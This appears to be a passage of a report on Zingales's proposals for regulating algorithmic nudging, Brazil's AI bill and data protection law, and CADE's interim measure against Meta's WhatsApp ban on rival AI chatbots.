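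In his 2021 letter to the CMA, Zingales argued that algorithms make it harder to police tying, which means forcing customers to take one product with another. A dominant company that knows its customers' biases can make it very likely that they will "choose" what it wants, and so get the effect of tying without doing what the law requires for proof of it. He did not want companies to escape the rules by offering only an appearance of choice, but he also did not want regulators to take away conveniences that people like.

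He proposed three tests, which he and Erica Bakonyi credit to the economist Richard Thaler:

- **Transparency.** The nudge must be open and not misleading. The more it replaces a person's own deliberation, the more conspicuous the warning must be. Where ordinary people could not make sense of a disclosure, he suggested approval by expert review boards and regular monitoring.
- **Easy opt-out.** Refusing should be as simple as possible. He did not treat this as an absolute condition, because a nudge that takes several steps to refuse may still do consumers much more good than harm.
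- **Benefit.** The nudge must make people better off. Competition law looks at the effect on consumers across the whole market, whereas consumer and data protection law are more concerned with the person whom the company nudged.

The Italian WhatsApp decision, which he also discussed in a 2017 article, "Between a rock and two hard places", is a useful test of these criteria. In its 2016 notice, WhatsApp hid the option to refuse behind a link, which fails on transparency and opt-out, and the deadline made refusal even harder. The benefit is also doubtful, because the purpose of sharing the data with Facebook was advertising.

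The Italian authority needed only consumer law to stop the practice. Zingales suggested that a competition authority could use such a breach of consumer law as evidence that a dominant company was not competing on the merits. He admitted it was unclear how far competition law alone could go when people could still choose a rival.

### Brazil's consumer code and the LGPD

WhatsApp showed everyone the same screen, but Zingales and Bakonyi were more worried about hypernudging, in which algorithms use large amounts of personal data to personalise the nudge in real time. They imagine an online pharmaceutical company that profiles a man using his medical data. He is falling into debt, and the company texts him attractive prices for products that suit his condition. They expected such messages to work even on people who did not want to buy.

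They first considered whether Brazil's consumer code of 1990 could deal with this. The code forbids sellers to exploit a customer's weakness or ignorance, and a judge can place the burden of proof on the company. But it applies only after the harm has happened, and does not require a company to assess a nudge in advance or keep records of it. It covers consumer purchases, so it generally leaves out political persuasion and people acting in the course of business. Businesspeople can invoke it if they prove they were vulnerable, but proving this is difficult when the company has not published its studies of the nudge's effects.

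Zingales and Bakonyi found better tools in the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018. It requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or the company's "legitimate interest". They considered consent the only possible basis for a nudge that uses sensitive data such as health records. To rely on legitimate interest, a company should identify a lawful and concrete interest, use only the data it needs, weigh its interest against people's rights and expectations, and adopt safeguards. For high-risk uses, it should also prepare an impact report.

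They proposed building the three tests into this assessment. A company could rely on legitimate interest for a nudge only if the nudge benefited the person, was transparent, and offered an opt-out in proportion to how far it intruded on the person's thinking. They took a scale of intrusion from the legal scholar Robert Baldwin. The lowest level is plain information. The middle level covers nudges that exploit inertia in a way people can easily notice, such as automatic enrolment as an organ donor with clear instructions for leaving. The highest level covers nudges that work in ways people can hardly perceive, and these need the most obvious opt-out.

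This would force companies to think about a nudge before using it, which the consumer code does not do. But the company would carry out the assessment itself, so there is again a risk of box-ticking. The LGPD also does not apply to a nudge that uses no personal data, such as a default setting that is the same for everyone.

The authors also acknowledged weaknesses in the LGPD. People can ask for a review of a fully automated decision, but unlike in Europe, they have no right to human intervention or to contest the decision, so the authors wanted specific legislation too. Of three American bills they examined, they preferred the Social Media NUDGE Act of 2022, under which national scientific academies would study which changes to social media reduce harm before a regulator required any. They mainly regretted that the bill gave users no part in the process.

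### From the CMA to the Brazilian Senate

Zingales took these ideas to regulators in two countries. His letter to the CMA in March 2021 included the safe harbour and the nudging tests, as well as a suggestion that would partly solve the box-ticking problem. Authorities could examine a dominant company's datasets in confidence and repeat its design process to find out whether it could have predicted the harm, so they would not have to trust the company's own tests. He also called for quick ways for competition, consumer and data protection authorities to work together.

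In June 2022 he made largely the same case, in Portuguese, to a commission of jurists that the Brazilian Senate had asked to draft a law on AI. He attached the 2019 article and the paper with Bakonyi and added that regulators should base their standards on evidence about consumers' actual biases.

The commission delivered its draft in December 2022, and the president of the Senate introduced it as Bill 2338 in May 2023. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024. That version gives people affected by high-risk AI systems the right to an explanation, to contest a decision and to have a human review it. These are close to the rights that Zingales and Bakonyi had found missing from the LGPD. The amended bill also bans AI systems that induce people to behave in ways that harm health, safety or other fundamental rights. This ban would cover some of the worst nudges, but it is much narrower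 than the three tests.

There is no equivalent of his safe harbour from competition law. The rights to explanation and review are for people affected by a system's decisions, whereas he designed notice and explanation for businesses like Lantern. The overlap is weak evidence of his influence, since European data protection law already contained similar rights and the jurists could have taken them from there.

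The Chamber of Deputies may still change the bill. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported in June that the Chamber was still drafting its version and that its president, Hugo Motta, wanted to talk to the Senate first. Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro is responsible for the draft, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. In July Congress put off the vote until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

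## What has he written about AI markets and data in Brazil and Latin America?

Bill 2338 is mainly about how AI systems treat people, but Zingales has also written about who controls those systems. He and Henrique Almeida Bazan, a co-author of the book on the electoral court, wrote the chapter "Concentração e IA Generativa: O Corredor Estreito do Open Source" ("Concentration and generative AI: the narrow corridor of open source"). It covers market concentration in generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and the role of open-source models.

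The chapter appears in Bioni, Alves and colleagues' *Inteligência Artificial* (2026), a collection of 37 chapters on AI regulation. FGV dates the book to 2025. Rodrigo Pacheco, who was president of the Senate when it passed Bill 2338, wrote in the preface that the book could guide the Chamber of Deputies towards a better text. None of the recent publications that FGV Direito Rio lists for Zingales is about catastrophic risk from AI.

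### Why the corridor is narrow

Training a leading model takes huge amounts of computing power and data, which few companies can afford. According to *AI monopolies* in Economic Policy, the researchers Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra also expect AI companies to merge or ally with chip makers, owners of data and sellers of consumer products. Distribution is a further barrier, because a company with a popular app can quickly offer its assistant to millions of existing users, while a newcomer has to build a user base first.

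Open models help with some of this. Their developers publish what others need to run and adapt them, such as the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the code and sometimes the training data. CADE's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a paper for the OECD, notes that developers and users can customise such models for many tasks.

A start-up that uses a free AI model avoids the cost of training one from scratch. But it still needs computers to run the model and a way to reach customers, and it depends on the original developer for new versions. A large company can give its model away and still profit by supplying the computers and the access to customers. "Narrow corridor" therefore seems a fair description of the options left to other companies.

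### Mergers and digital ecosystems

A company that lacks data or distribution can also buy a business that has it. Competition authorities have long experience with mergers between rivals or between a supplier and its customer. A conglomerate merger joins companies that have neither relationship, such as a messaging service and a maker of fitness trackers. The deal removes no direct competitor, but the buyer may be able to combine their data or use one popular product to promote the other.

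"Digital Platform Ecosystems and Conglomerate Mergers" (2022), by Zingales and B. Renzetti, reviews Brazil's record on such mergers. That year, Zingales and Paula Farani, a former CADE commissioner, also edited a book on applying competition law to digital ecosystems. An ecosystem here is a group of products, often from many companies, that work together around a central platform whose owner sets the rules.

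He has also written about financial technology, where newcomers often lack data. Two of his 2023 publications deal with abuses of dominance that involve data, and a third deals with open banking and instant payments. Under open banking, a bank must share a customer's data with a rival if the customer asks. The customer can then get a loan offer from a company they have never dealt with.

### WhatsApp and its rivals' chatbots

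Merger control does not help when a company builds the second product itself. Meta, which owns WhatsApp and Facebook, launched its assistant Meta AI inside WhatsApp in October 2024. A year later, WhatsApp published terms for its business service that banned companies whose main product was an AI assistant. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers, but existing chatbot providers had to stop using the service by 15 January 2026.

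Two of them, Luzia and Zapia, complained to CADE on 21 November 2025. According to Gomes's *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* (2026), they said that most of their Brazilian users reached them through WhatsApp, and that Meta had encouraged AI developers to build on the app for about two years before shutting them out.

On 12 January CADE opened an inquiry and issued an interim measure suspending the ban while it investigated, with a penalty of R$250,000 a day for disobeying. Meta persuaded a federal court to suspend the measure, which let Meta apply its new terms, but the court reversed itself on 3 March. The next day, CADE's tribunal unanimously rejected Meta's appeal.

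CADE can impose an interim measure without proving that a company broke the law, as long as there is a plausible case and a risk of harm that would be hard to repair later. It uses this power sparingly. Gomes counted 80 requests in CADE's database, of which it had granted 26. He found a plausible case here because WhatsApp has about 148 million users in Brazil and the new terms would exclude Meta AI's competitors from it. He thought waiting for a final decision could leave those competitors out of the market.

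Meta complained, understandably, that it was carrying its rivals' traffic for free. Businesses pay WhatsApp to send marketing messages but not to reply to customers, and the chatbots' answers counted as replies. Meta also said the chatbots were overloading its systems and cited three outages. Gomes replied that Meta had shown no technical link between the outages and the chatbots, and that it was unlikely to have let the chatbots stay until January if the danger were urgent. Italy's competition authority had imposed a similar measure in December 2025, and nobody had reported damage to WhatsApp there.

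The argument that the chatbots needed WhatsApp was weaker. Meta produced figures to show that Luzia and Zapia already had many users on their own apps. Gomes left the question to the inquiry and accepted that CADE could withdraw the measure if most people turned out to use those apps. But he pointed out that Brazilian mobile plans include free data for WhatsApp, which makes a chatbot there cheaper to use than a separate app. Zingales and his co-authors had also mentioned this free data in 2023.

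Because the court had let the ban take effect for a time, Gomes also ordered Meta to readmit within five days the chatbots it had excluded. Meta then told CADE that it would charge for their messages. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta's update*, the price from 11 March was $0.0625 per message. At that rate, sending one person 20 answers a day would cost the chatbot company about $37 a month.

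In April CADE's tribunal held that the charge broke the interim measure, because the chatbots had previously used WhatsApp for free. It upheld the daily fine until Meta fully complied. Gomes linked the charge to "constructive refusal to deal", in which a dominant company sets terms so costly for a rival that they have the same effect as a refusal. Meta argued that the measure did not forbid charging and that its price was commercially reasonable.

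The ruling makes sense for preserving the market during an inquiry. It would be harder to defend as a permanent rule, since Meta would have to serve competitors for free however much they cost it. That question was still open in April, when CADE was demanding information from major users of WhatsApp's business service (Baumert, 2026, *Brazil's CADE queries WhatsApp clients over API access, AI chatbot distribution*). In June the European Commission also ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival assistants (Jornal Económico, 2026, *Comissão Europeia obriga Meta a reabrir WhatsApp a assistentes de IA*).

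The original ban was an easier case than the ones Zingales discussed in his 2019 article on algorithms and intent. Meta excluded its rivals with a written rule, so CADE did not have to work out what an engineer could have foreseen. CADE issued its interim measure 52 days after the complaint, avoiding the long delay that Zingales had criticised in the Google Shopping case.

Bill 4675, which Zingales supports, would let CADE monitor digital markets before anyone complains, as well as investigate after a complaint. The Chamber of Deputies has passed it, but the Senate has not yet voted, according to Magalhães (2026) in *PL das big techs*. Folha de S.Paulo's *Governo Lula e relator querem aprovar regulação concorrencial das big techs* (2026) reported in October that the government wanted the bill passed by the end of the year because a more right-wing Congress could block it in 2027. The United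 States also opposes the bill.

### Data protection and AI in Latin America

Zingales's work with Belli on Latin America is mostly about personal data. Much of the early work is about the pandemic, which reached Brazil before the country's data protection law, the LGPD, had come into force. In 2020 they published a chapter called "Brazilian Data Protection Under Covid-19: Legal Certainty Is the Main Casualty". That year Zingales also wrote on his own about using the American Convention on Human Rights against a government that fails to protect people's data. He also published an essay on pandemic denial in Brazil, in which he called open data "an essential safeguard for evidence-based policy-making".

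Their 2022 article, "Data Protection and Artificial Intelligence Inequalities and Regulations in Latin America", extended this work to AI. In 2024 they published "Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil" with Walter Gaspar, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on how modern states use the technology.

Facial recognition is a difficult subject for Brazilian law because the LGPD covers only some uses of it. The law classes biometric data, such as the measurements of a face, as sensitive and limits what a company may do with it. But it does not apply to data that the state uses solely for public security or criminal investigation, which it leaves to separate legislation. A shop that scans its customers' faces therefore has to follow the whole LGPD, while police who scan the same people on the street are exempt from most of it.

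The pair then wrote about cooperation between countries in a 2024 article on data protection in Latin America and in "Building Sovereign and Integrated Data Governance, from Latin America to the G20" (2025). Sovereignty and integration are hard to reconcile, because a government that wants sovereignty over its citizens' data may try to keep the data at home or control who can use it abroad, while integration requires data to cross borders under rules that several countries accept.

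The LGPD is meant to do some of both. It allows a company to send personal data to a country that protects it adequately, or to other countries under safeguards such as standard contract clauses. Zingales and Erica Bakonyi wrote the commentary on the articles governing these transfers for a 2025 guide to the law. A July 2025 CPDP LatAm publication, which he wrote with Belli and two others, also covers the taxation of data.

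He has also written about interoperability, the ability of separate services to work together. In one paper, he and Belli proposed it as a way to open up digital ecosystems in the BRICS. Another paper, for the G20's network of think tanks, is about applying it to social media. If people could message their WhatsApp contacts from a different app, they could leave WhatsApp without losing touch with anyone. This would reduce their dependence on Meta more directly than an order to admit rival chatbots, which still leaves everyone on WhatsApp.
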